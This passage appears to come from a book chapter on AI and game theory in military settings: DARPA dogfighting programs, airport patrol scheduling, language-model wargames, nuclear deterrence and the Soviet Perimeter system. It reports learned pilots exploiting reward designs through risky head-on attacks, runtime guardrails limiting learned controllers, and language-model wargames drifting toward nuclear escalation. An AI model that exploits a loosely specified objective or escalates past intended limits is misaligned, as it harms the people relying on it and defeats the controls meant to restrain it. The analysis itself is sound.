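Lockheed Martin's team published its reward in full. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, start from the contest's own scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

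$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500}.$$

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when it had taken enough damage or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

A beginner can't learn much from this score. Even at 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across, so a program that moves at random will hardly ever get its opponent inside it and find out that this earns points. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards that the program could earn, or lose, 50 times a second:

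| Aim | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Position | Up to 1 point for being behind the opponent and pointing at it, down to −1 in a bad position |
| Approach | Points for closing in from behind, and a penalty when the opponent does so |
| Hits | About 3 points for having the opponent in the gun's cone |
| Survival | A penalty of about 3 points for being in the opponent's cone |
| Avoiding the ground | A penalty that begins near 1,400 feet and reaches 4 points by 1,200 |

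Pope and colleagues used different combinations of these rewards to train three programs, and trained a fourth to choose between them ten times a second. One of the three tried to get behind its opponent, as pilots learn to do. The other two were "shooters" that concentrated on aiming. One shooter got a larger reward for hits at close range, and it learned to take the most damaging shots even if they left it open to a counter-attack. The other got the same reward for a hit at nearly any range and tended to hold a firing position.

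DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards often encourage behaviour that the designer didn't intend. APL preferred to start its own program on easier fights and make them harder in stages, as the designers of the Generals.io program did with their maps. Lockheed Martin had pilots and other experts watch its programs fly, and adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right.

### Head-on attacks

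Pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot without being shot at. Heron's program often won by flying straight at its opponent and firing, a difficult shot that pilots rarely attempt. Lockheed Martin's program also attacked head-on, which can be explained by its published reward.

The shooters had no reward for being behind the opponent. Instead they had a penalty that depended only on how far their own nose pointed away from it. Putting three situations into the two formulas gives these rewards for position alone:

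| Situation | Program trained to get behind | Shooters |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 1 | 0 |
| Head-on, each pointing at the other | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind, pointing at the program | −1 | −1 |

The shooters can score no higher than zero, so a head-on approach is as good for them as being on the opponent's tail, while for the program in the middle column it is as bad as being chased. The shooters still paid a penalty for being in the opponent's cone, but they could more than make up for it by aiming faster and more accurately. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 feet apart in 1.4 seconds. In that time, a program that acts 50 times a second can correct its aim about 70 times, while a pilot can make a few corrections at most.

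At that speed, the aircraft would collide 0.3 seconds later unless one of them turned. None of Lockheed Martin's rewards accounted for this danger. One program was penalised for getting too close, but only from behind, because the penalty was meant to stop it from overshooting an opponent it was chasing.

US Air Force training rules prohibit pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire the gun, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger began the match by following these rules, but the program didn't have to. Part of the 5–0 result therefore reflects a difference in rules rather than skill. Heron hasn't published its reward, so we can only infer that its program attacked head-on for the same reason as Lockheed Martin's, but the contest's scoring gave neither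 program an incentive to avoid head-on attacks.

This doesn't make the head-on attack a mistake. Suppose that it destroys the enemy 70 per cent of the time, loses the program's own aircraft 10 per cent of the time, and destroys both in the remaining 20 per cent. A cautious approach wins 50 per cent, loses 10 per cent and otherwise ends without a result. Let the enemy's aircraft be worth 1:

| Value of own aircraft | Head-on attack | Cautious approach |
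|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (a cheap drone) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 1 (a zero-sum score) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 (an expensive jet with a pilot) | 0 | 0.2 |

With these numbers, caution is better once a side values its own aircraft at more than twice the enemy's. An air force might therefore want its drones, but not its crewed jets, to attack head-on, and a program trained for drones would be dangerous in a crewed jet.

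### Flying the X-62A

Pope and colleagues found that moving the same network to a different graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

For tests in a real aircraft, DARPA used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, programs from APL and three companies flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot on board was ready to take over. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), there were no major problems, but the results differed in some respects from the simulations.

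In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed that covers that distance in 1.1 seconds. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to switch the program off during these dogfights.

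To get this far, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. They also trained and tested the programs on safety limits and combat rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), these covered collisions with the ground and other aircraft, stress on the airframe, whether the line of fire was clear, and the training rules for human pilots, which Heron's program had been free to ignore in 2020. Engineers can therefore build in the restraint that the simulated programs lacked, if they know in advance which rules they need.

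Another way to enforce such limits is to put separate software between the pilot or program and the controls. *Guardrails*, a system of this kind, uses control barrier functions. In the simplest case, engineers define a number *h* that is positive while the aircraft is safe, such as its height above a floor, and allow only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h.$$

If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet a second, but one 100 feet above it may descend at only 10 feet a second. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A in September 2024, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human pilot was flying in these tests, so they don't show how well the system would restrain a learned program that had found an unexpected manoeuvre.

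The public still doesn't know who won the 2023 dogfights because officials refused to give the results for reasons of "national security", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won missed much of what the tests were about. That is fair if the tests were meant to find out whether a learned program could fly safely, but without the results, the flights provide no public evidence that programs fight better than pilots in the air. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he didn't say whether he meant flights or simulations.

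The program still had information that no enemy would provide. Search, a test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A's programs received the opponent's data directly instead of working it out from sensors. This data consisted of fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data a second, with false alarms and gaps. Search adds that the aircraft had not faced opponents who withheld this data.

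### Several aircraft at long range

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), targets most of these gaps. It began looking for contractors in November 2022 and aims to develop programs for battles between several aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles. DARPA's *AIR* lists real sensors, uncertainty about both sides and deception among the problems that earlier research had avoided.

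Long-range combat is much more like Stratego than like the duel in Banger's simulator, because each side sees only part of what the other is doing. An aircraft also carries few missiles, so a program may waste one by firing early, but if it waits it may be shot at first. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) describes a free simulator for this kind of fight. A program trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5 per cent of its fights in four other types of aircraft, once engineers had adapted the low-level controls to each type. That is a respectable result without retraining, but a simulator can't show how well the program would cope with a real radar.

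The Air Force has therefore fitted ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. Test flights of the equipment began in June 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI program had controlled one of the aircraft. A test pilot took off, handed control to the program and took it back to land. James Valpiani, who then managed AIR, told Aerospace America that the programs would have to use the same sensors as the rest of the fleet and make decisions with the same incomplete information as human pilots.

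The tests will follow the order in which pilots train, starting with dogfights, then duels at increasing distances, then fights of two against two and four against four. The programs will also face electronic warfare at some point. Programs now "routinely" fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, but long-range combat was still the next step in September 2026. Valpiani said in July that hard questions remained about how well such programs perform and how far people can trust them. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR and won't say which companies wrote the programs.

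If the tests succeed, the Air Force plans to use the results in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed ones. It reportedly plans to have more than a thousand of them, which would give an enemy a strong reason to look for learned weaknesses like KataGo's. Pope and colleagues found that the results of their three programs depended heavily on the opponent and the starting position, so wins against a few test pilots wouldn't rule out such a weakness. There is also no established way to certify a learned program to fly an aircraft, as Valpiani pointed out in 2024.

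### Before and after the fight

Kendall argued that people have to stay out of the way because they react more slowly than machines. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, though he thought people could still supervise. He is probably right about a gunfight that lasts seconds. The safety pilots on the X-62A could take control whenever they were worried, because losing a practice fight did no harm. In a real fight, a pilot who takes control may lose the aircraft as a result, and so will hesitate to do it.

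But the advantage of speed applies to aiming and turning, which the programs have practised. In the AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A tests, before the program took control, people had already decided that there would be a fight. The program didn't have to judge whether an unidentified aircraft was hostile, whether shooting it down would bring in another country, or whether to let it leave. A crew that meets a foreign aircraft near a border often has minutes to make these decisions, so saving a few tenths of a second would make little difference.

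A reward designed for a duel could also lead to the wrong decision about whether to pursue a retreating aircraft. An enemy pilot who gives up and flies home turns the aircraft's tail towards the pursuer. Lockheed Martin's reward for position rates this as the best situation for the program, which earns more by closing in. Nobody designed the reward for this decision, and the contest included no reason to let an opponent go. A commander who wanted to end a border clash before it spread would have to include that aim in the reward or not let the program make the decision.

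## Security patrols and battle planning: game theory in official use

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on game theory, to choose which roads should have checkpoints and which terminals should have patrols with dogs. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California wrote ARMOR and also built IRIS, which schedules US air marshals on flights, and PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols. The Coast Guard started using PROTECT in the port of Boston in April 2011 and later extended it to New York.

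Armed forces would like similar help with planning battles. Most of what they have to show so far is contracts, prototypes and experiments.

### Letting the attacker watch

In the two-site game, the defender and the attacker choose at the same time. At an airport, however, an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks before choosing a target. Tambe's group therefore used a leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The defender commits to a random schedule. The attacker learns how often guards cover each target, but not where they are that day, and then strikes the most attractive target. The defender anticipates this response when choosing how often to guard each target.

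By the minimax theorem, the defender in a zero-sum game loses nothing if the attacker learns the frequencies. In other games, the defender can even benefit. Suppose the defender still loses 3 at site A and 1 at site B, but the attacker only wants publicity and values both sites at 1. If the defender guards A with probability *p*, the attacker expects 1 − *p* from striking A and *p* from striking B. Guarding A 51 per cent of the time is enough to send the attacker to B, and the defender loses 0.51 on average. If both sides chose at the same time, the defender would lose 0.75 on average at equilibrium, because the attacker would still strike A one time in four.

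The catch is that this attacker must notice a difference of two percentage points and act on it. PROTECT instead assumes that attackers make mistakes, and make fewer of them when the mistakes are costly. In this model, called quantal response, the probability that the attacker strikes A is

$$q_A=\frac{e^{\lambda U_A}}{e^{\lambda U_A}+e^{\lambda U_B}},$$

where *U* is the attacker's expected gain at each site. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and if it is very large, the attacker nearly always picks the better site. With λ at 4, the defender's average losses in the example change a good deal:

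| Share of time guarding A | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to an attacker who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 69% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best of these four plans against a perfect attacker is the worst against a fallible one.

ARMOR deals with a different uncertainty, which is who the attacker might be. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that it solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender lists several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability, and the program finds the schedule that does best on average. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) report that the airport's security experts supply the information for the calculation. The police can then adjust the schedule to fit local constraints or new intelligence, but doing so too often would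 bring back the habits that the random schedule was meant to remove.

### Did the patrols deter anyone?

People are bad at being random, and according to Sinha, in *Physical security to cybersecurity*, predictability was the key weakness of the schedules they had designed. For example, the Coast Guard's earlier patrols in Boston had followed a weekly pattern, with noticeably fewer on some days than others. A team of mock attackers assessed the port before and after PROTECT and judged the new patrols a better deterrent.

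This is reasonable evidence that the schedules became harder to predict. It doesn't show that anyone called off an attack, which is much harder to establish because attacks are so rare. If an airport would normally suffer one every 20 years and a new schedule halved the rate, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 78 per cent with the new schedule and 60 per cent without it. The police could therefore learn very little from a decade without an attack, and not much from a single attack either. In November 2013 a gunman killed a security officer in one of the Los Angeles terminals, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without ARMOR.

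Fare dodging is easier to study than bombings because it happens every day. Tambe's group also wrote schedules for ticket inspections on Los Angeles trains, and reported that officers using these schedules in a field trial caught more fare dodgers than with a simpler random schedule. This supports the method, but fare dodgers can learn from being caught and try again, while a bomber may get only one attempt.

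### Strategy Robot and DARPA

Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker program Libratus with Noam Brown, founded a company called Strategy Robot to bring this kind of technology to the military. In 2018 the US Army awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Sandholm wouldn't discuss the details, and the public record doesn't show how well the software worked or whether a commander ever used it to plan an operation.

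DARPA has funded several related projects. In the late 2010s it announced one to apply methods for imperfect-information games, such as poker, to "complex military decision-making". In 2020 it hired nine teams for Gamebreaker, which used commercial video games. Game designers try to keep the sides balanced, so that no unit or tactic wins every time. Gamebreaker's teams wrote programs to measure this balance and find changes that would upset it. The project's manager hoped that the same methods could later find ways to unbalance military wargames.

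In a later programme, SCEPTER, DARPA wanted software to search a simplified simulation for surprising courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, and then test the best ones in a more detailed simulator that people trust. The second test would catch some plans that exploit errors in the simplified simulation, like Eurisko's chip design that worked only on a Möbius strip, but it wouldn't catch plans that exploit errors both simulators share.

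At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Christian Darken and Scotty Black, a Marine Corps officer, trained agents to play Atlatl, a simple wargame with a board of hexagons. The agents could handle small battles, but learning got much harder as the researchers added units and enlarged the map, so they divided the decisions among several levels of command, as an army does. These agents have played many games, but only in research.

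Newer projects are closer to the planning that staff officers do. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) presents game-theoretic algorithms for creating plans and matching them against an enemy's, and it cites Pluribus and Cicero alongside the US Army's manual on operations. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes a system for producing and evaluating tactical plans when time is short. Neither paper is evidence that soldiers have used such a system in combat.

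### The virtual commander and Ender's Foundry

Chinese researchers have done similar work. In 2017 Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat leading human players 7–1 in a national wargame contest. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a team at the National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" to take the place of a senior commander in large computer wargames. Its designers can give it a particular personality, and they limited its memory to make its decisions more like a person's. According to the report, the program was confined to the laboratory.

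A year later, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using a DeepSeek language model could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That figure does not show how good the assessments were.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 turned several of these ideas into official projects. One, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up the development of AI-based simulations. Another, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy describes the department's goals but isn't evidence that the software works.

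Some military headquarters already use AI tools. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe command software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and suggests how to attack targets. Such software need not calculate an enemy's best response, so its use doesn't show that commanders rely on game theory. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is uncertain how far they have brought it into real military decisions.

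### Why battles are harder to plan than patrols

A patrol scheduler has few choices. There are only 56 ways to send three dog teams to eight terminals. A commander who can give each of 20 units any of ten orders has 10²⁰ combinations for a single turn, without counting the enemy's responses. Programs have handled enormous numbers of possibilities in Stratego, but a Stratego player moves one piece at a time, while a commander moves many units at once.

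Those units also have to work together when communications fail. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in an Australian Army journal, warns about the "price of anarchy", which is what a team loses when each member pursues its own goal. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve two years in total if both stay silent and four if both testify, but testifying is the sensible choice for each. Two drones from different manufacturers could similarly waste missiles if each earns credit for hitting the most valuable target and neither can tell what the other is doing.

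Setting the payoffs is a bigger problem. Airport police can agree that a bomb in a crowded terminal is worse than one in an empty car park. Officers planning a battle may disagree about whether taking a town is worth 500 casualties, and their government may change its mind halfway through. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the researcher John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames tend towards escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of fighting. The goal can also affect escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame with AI players in which nuclear use appeared once one side had an explicit objective.

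Commanders often don't know what the enemy wants, either. ARMOR can average over several types of attacker, but it will still go wrong if the real attacker isn't one of them. A general who assumes the enemy wants to seize a port may misread one who only wants a stronger negotiating position. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* describes a simpler mistake, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, in which a planner treats an opponent's deliberate moves as chance. The article adds that programs for chess, Go and poker avoid this mistake but assume purely competitive opponents.

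Finally, the results depend on the simulator. Suppose its designers assume each missile hits 80 per cent of the time when the true figure is 50 per cent. The simulator will put the chance that at least one of two missiles hits at 96 per cent, when the real chance is 75 per cent. After 10,000 runs, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points but would still be wrong by 21 points. As *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) recounts, Garry Brewer and Bruce Blair argued in 1979 that computer simulations of crises might mislead policymakers because they couldn't capture the complexity of real crises.

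### The case against using AI wargames for decisions

Language models seem to offer a way around fixed rules because they can take part in open-ended wargames, where players can propose any action in words and an adjudicator decides what happens. A model can act as a player, the adjudicator, or both. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, sees this as the source of the danger, because the model's text then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world.

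Matlin names five ways in which such games can fail. The examples in the table are invented to illustrate them:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A staff runs the game until it supports a plan they had already chosen, then presents the plan as the game's finding |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that a blockade failed, and nobody can trace why |
| Role collapse | The model playing an enemy general gradually starts to reason like a Western analyst |
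| Escalation through adjudication | Both sides act cautiously, but the adjudicator reports mass casualties, so their next moves are harsher |
| Failure of strategic imagination | A hundred games produce a hundred versions of the same three plans |

Matlin concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power already write them. For a wargame, it might have to show that the rulings stay much the same when someone rewords the scenario, and that a reviewer can trace each conclusion to the events behind it. Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks can't establish this. For now, he would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions,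 but wouldn't treat a good result as proof that an agent is safe.

The demand is strict, and human wargames don't meet it either. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) points out that human adjudicators can dominate a game, and that a game may look valid but mislead the people who rely on it. If every game needed a safety case, governments would have to stop using most of the games they already run. However, officers can question a human adjudicator afterwards, and another adjudicator will probably have different biases. A single language model could give the same slanted ruling in thousands of games, which would look like thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

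Writing the safety case would also be difficult. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that without legal standards, the people with an interest in deploying a system choose what counts as acceptable risk. Company secrecy and military classification make it hard for outsiders to check their decisions.

### Using AI to find more options

Supporters of automated wargames can accept much of this and still want to use them. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that AI's value lies in mapping many plausible routes a crisis could take, rather than in prediction. This is useful because the history of nuclear crises is so short. Cost is another argument for automation. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars,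 so few planners can afford to play the same crisis 20 times.

Several groups have built and tried such games. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article published by the CIA, presents a system that can respond to any move a player makes and add unexpected events. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen (2024) reports that language models improved results in scenarios from a commercial wargame. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia against NATO allies in an Arctic conflict. Each turn, it had to make one national decision and weigh its objectives against the risk of escalation. The organisers ran the game to evaluate the AI adversary itself, which is close to the use Matlin recommends.

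This argument is strongest when people treat the output as a list of ideas. If an automated game suggests that an enemy might cut an undersea cable before moving any ships, a planner can check whether the cable is exposed. The idea may be useful even if the program is poor at estimating its likelihood. But a claim that the enemy will cut the cable in 30 per cent of crises depends on the model's choices resembling those of real leaders. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about people. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further, saying that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture "how weird people are".

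Researchers could measure whether automated play widens the options. They could give the same crisis to several teams of officers, some with a model and some without, and have judges who don't know which teams used it count the distinct workable plans. If the model only adds longer descriptions of plans the officers already had, the case for using it is weak. Officers might also stop looking once they have a long list from the computer, and a list of 50 options can still omit the one the enemy chooses.

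Plans that people don't understand are also hard to verify. Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders may one day carry out strategies from AI systems that are incomprehensible but valid. Ataraxos made strange moves in Stratego, and its results showed that they worked. A commander with an incomprehensible battle plan would have only simulation results as evidence that it would work.

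### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the armed forces receive it. Exemptions from this review include supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

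The directive is stricter about testing. It requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures. KataGo's record against ordinary players would not meet that standard.

But the directive covers weapons, not planning software. A program that recommends attacking a bridge doesn't need the senior review if an officer gives the order, even if the officer has accepted every earlier recommendation. Matlin's safety case would fill part of this gap.

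No newer version of the directive appears to have become public in 2026, and contract terms that OpenAI published at the end of February still cited the January 2023 text. The policy around it has changed much more. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says that the US position on military AI has shifted rapidly. The January strategy required the department to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. An article in War on the Rocks argues that rushing evaluation to meet such a deadline is self-defeating, because operators will learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then bypass it. Operators could also trust a model too much, since the article notes that people tend to defer to confident recommendations with exact coordinates.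 Testers who wanted to train an attacker against each new model, as researchers did with KataGo, would have less than a month before soldiers started using it.

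## The nuclear standoff: first strikes, threats and automated retaliation

No two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so people who plan for nuclear war rely on theory more than other military planners do. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who once worked at RAND, developed much of that theory. He treated the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a general-sum game, because they were enemies but both wanted to avoid destruction. His work helps explain how two governments that prefer peace could still go to war, and why one of them might want a machine to control its missiles.

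### The fear of striking second

Suppose a country loses 60 if it strikes first, because some enemy missiles survive and hit back. If it waits, it loses 100 if the enemy strikes and nothing otherwise. When its leaders put the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first brings a smaller loss once *p* is above 60 per cent.

Now suppose better satellites and more accurate missiles cut the loss from striking first to 20. The threshold falls to 20 per cent. The leaders don't want war any more than before, but a scare they would once have waited out is now a reason to attack. The enemy knows this and has to take it into account.

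If each government knows that the other would lose 60 from a first strike, they are in a stag hunt, in which both waiting and both striking are equilibria. The danger grows when each is unsure about the other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether rational calculation alone could produce a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear increases the other's.

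A simple model shows how it could. Neither government knows how costly the other's leaders consider a first strike, and each thinks that any figure from 0 to 120 is equally likely. Each also sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for an unrelated reason, such as an accident. Leaders who fear an attack with probability 10 per cent will strike if their own figure is below 10, and one in 12 possible leaders has such a figure. The chance of an attack is therefore 10 per cent plus a twelfth of the remaining 90, or 17.5 per cent. But the other side can do the same sum, so leaders with figures up to 17.5 will now strike, and so on:

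| Step of reasoning | Figures from 0 to 120 (average 60) | Figures from 0 to 40 (average 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 23% | 83% |
| 3 | 27% | 100% |
| Eventually | 40% | 100% |

In the middle column, the fear of attack quadruples, though a government with the average figure of 60 still waits. In the last column, both governments conclude within three steps that they must strike, even though neither has moved a missile. Unlike a flash war, this doesn't require fast machines, since a government could go through all the steps in a week of meetings.

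Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first. One way to achieve it is to put missiles in hardened silos or submarines, so that enough would survive a first strike to inflict heavy damage in return. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980) points out that a disarmament treaty with a very low limit on missiles can make cheating more dangerous. Suppose that a missile fired at a silo destroys it half the time, and that a country needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack. If a treaty allows each side 20 missiles, an attacker who fires all of them leaves ten. But an attacker who has secretly kept another 20 can fire two at each silo and leave only five. If the treaty allows 200 a side, the same 20 hidden missiles reduce the number of survivors only from 100 to 95.

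### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In both, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but each driver would prefer the other to swerve. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes straight at random one time in ten, so they crash in one game in 100 on average.

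A driver can do better by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver, who now has to choose between payoffs of −1 and −10, will swerve. The first driver wins by giving up an option, something that could never help against a competent opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. But the trick works only if the other driver sees it in time, believes it and can still turn. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. Deciding whether to throw out the wheel is therefore another game of chicken, and it rewards whoever acts first.

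A government that threatens to start a nuclear war over a small territory may not be believed, because carrying out the threat could destroy it too. Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. He imagined two mountaineers roped together. One climber may not be believed if he threatens to jump, but he can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where both might fall by accident. The risk doesn't have to be large. If a country counts a nuclear strike as a loss of 100 and giving way as a loss of 5, it should give way once it puts the chance of a strike above 5 per cent.

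Governments can raise this risk by putting forces on alert or letting junior commanders launch weapons. Even then, a person usually has to decide to fire. A machine programmed to retaliate would do so regardless of the consequences, so it comes closer to removing the option of backing down.

Automated retaliation also removes the chance to correct a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Suppose a warning system has a 1 per cent chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm. Over 30 years, a machine that always responds has a 26 per cent chance of starting a war by accident. With an officer who catches nine false alarms in ten, the chance is 3 per cent. Designers could add an override, but an enemy who knows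 about it has less reason to believe the threat.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system for automated retaliation. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, reported in "Russia's Doomsday Weapons" (*New York Times*, 1993) that American intelligence had tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. He said the Soviets were testing a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack had killed or cut off the top commanders.

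Later accounts of the system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, describe it as only partly automatic. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

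In the best-supported accounts of Perimeter, a person made the final decision to launch. The evidence does not support the legend that the machine could destroy the world by itself, but much of that evidence comes from the recollections of former officers. One was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel whom *Wired* interviewed in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays his account that Perimeter came into service in 1985. It is harder to establish from outside whether Russia still uses Perimeter, and in what form.

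The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the purpose was to deter the United States. The film *Dr. Strangelove* mocked the same mistake and supplied the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). Yarynich and a second source, Zheleznyakov, said in the *Wired* article, which WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who knew the country could still retaliate after a devastating attack would feel less pressure to launch as soon as a warning came in.

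The numbers from the first-strike game show why this could work. If leaders think they lose 80 by waiting, rather than 100, because retaliation is guaranteed, they should strike first only when they put the chance of an attack above 75 per cent (60/80), rather than 60 per cent. This benefit doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about the system. However, this flattering explanation comes from people on the Soviet side looking back.

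### RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to detect preparations for an attack before any missile was launched. Its programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, announced it at a KGB conference in May 1981 and claimed that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 confirm that the programme existed, according to Unredacted (2014), a blog on declassified records. East German intelligence also took part. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents 233 pages of its translated files, which show that the work continued until 1989. In a letter of September 1984, published by the National Security Archive (2018), Viktor Chebrikov, by then the KGB's chairman, still wrote that the agency's most important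 task was not to miss a real threat of nuclear attack.

Part of this effort was a computer program that American documents call VRYAN. It was meant to compare the strength of the two sides and warn if the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that attacking first might be justified. It offered advice but had no control over weapons. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, according to which the program used more than 40,000 weighted elements and Soviet leaders had depended heavily on it.

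The KGB could not test VRYAN's weights against real outcomes, as Samuel's checkers program could with its games, because there had been no nuclear wars. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets also fed VRYAN selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. A government can mistake the output of such a program for independent evidence when it reflects the government's own fears.

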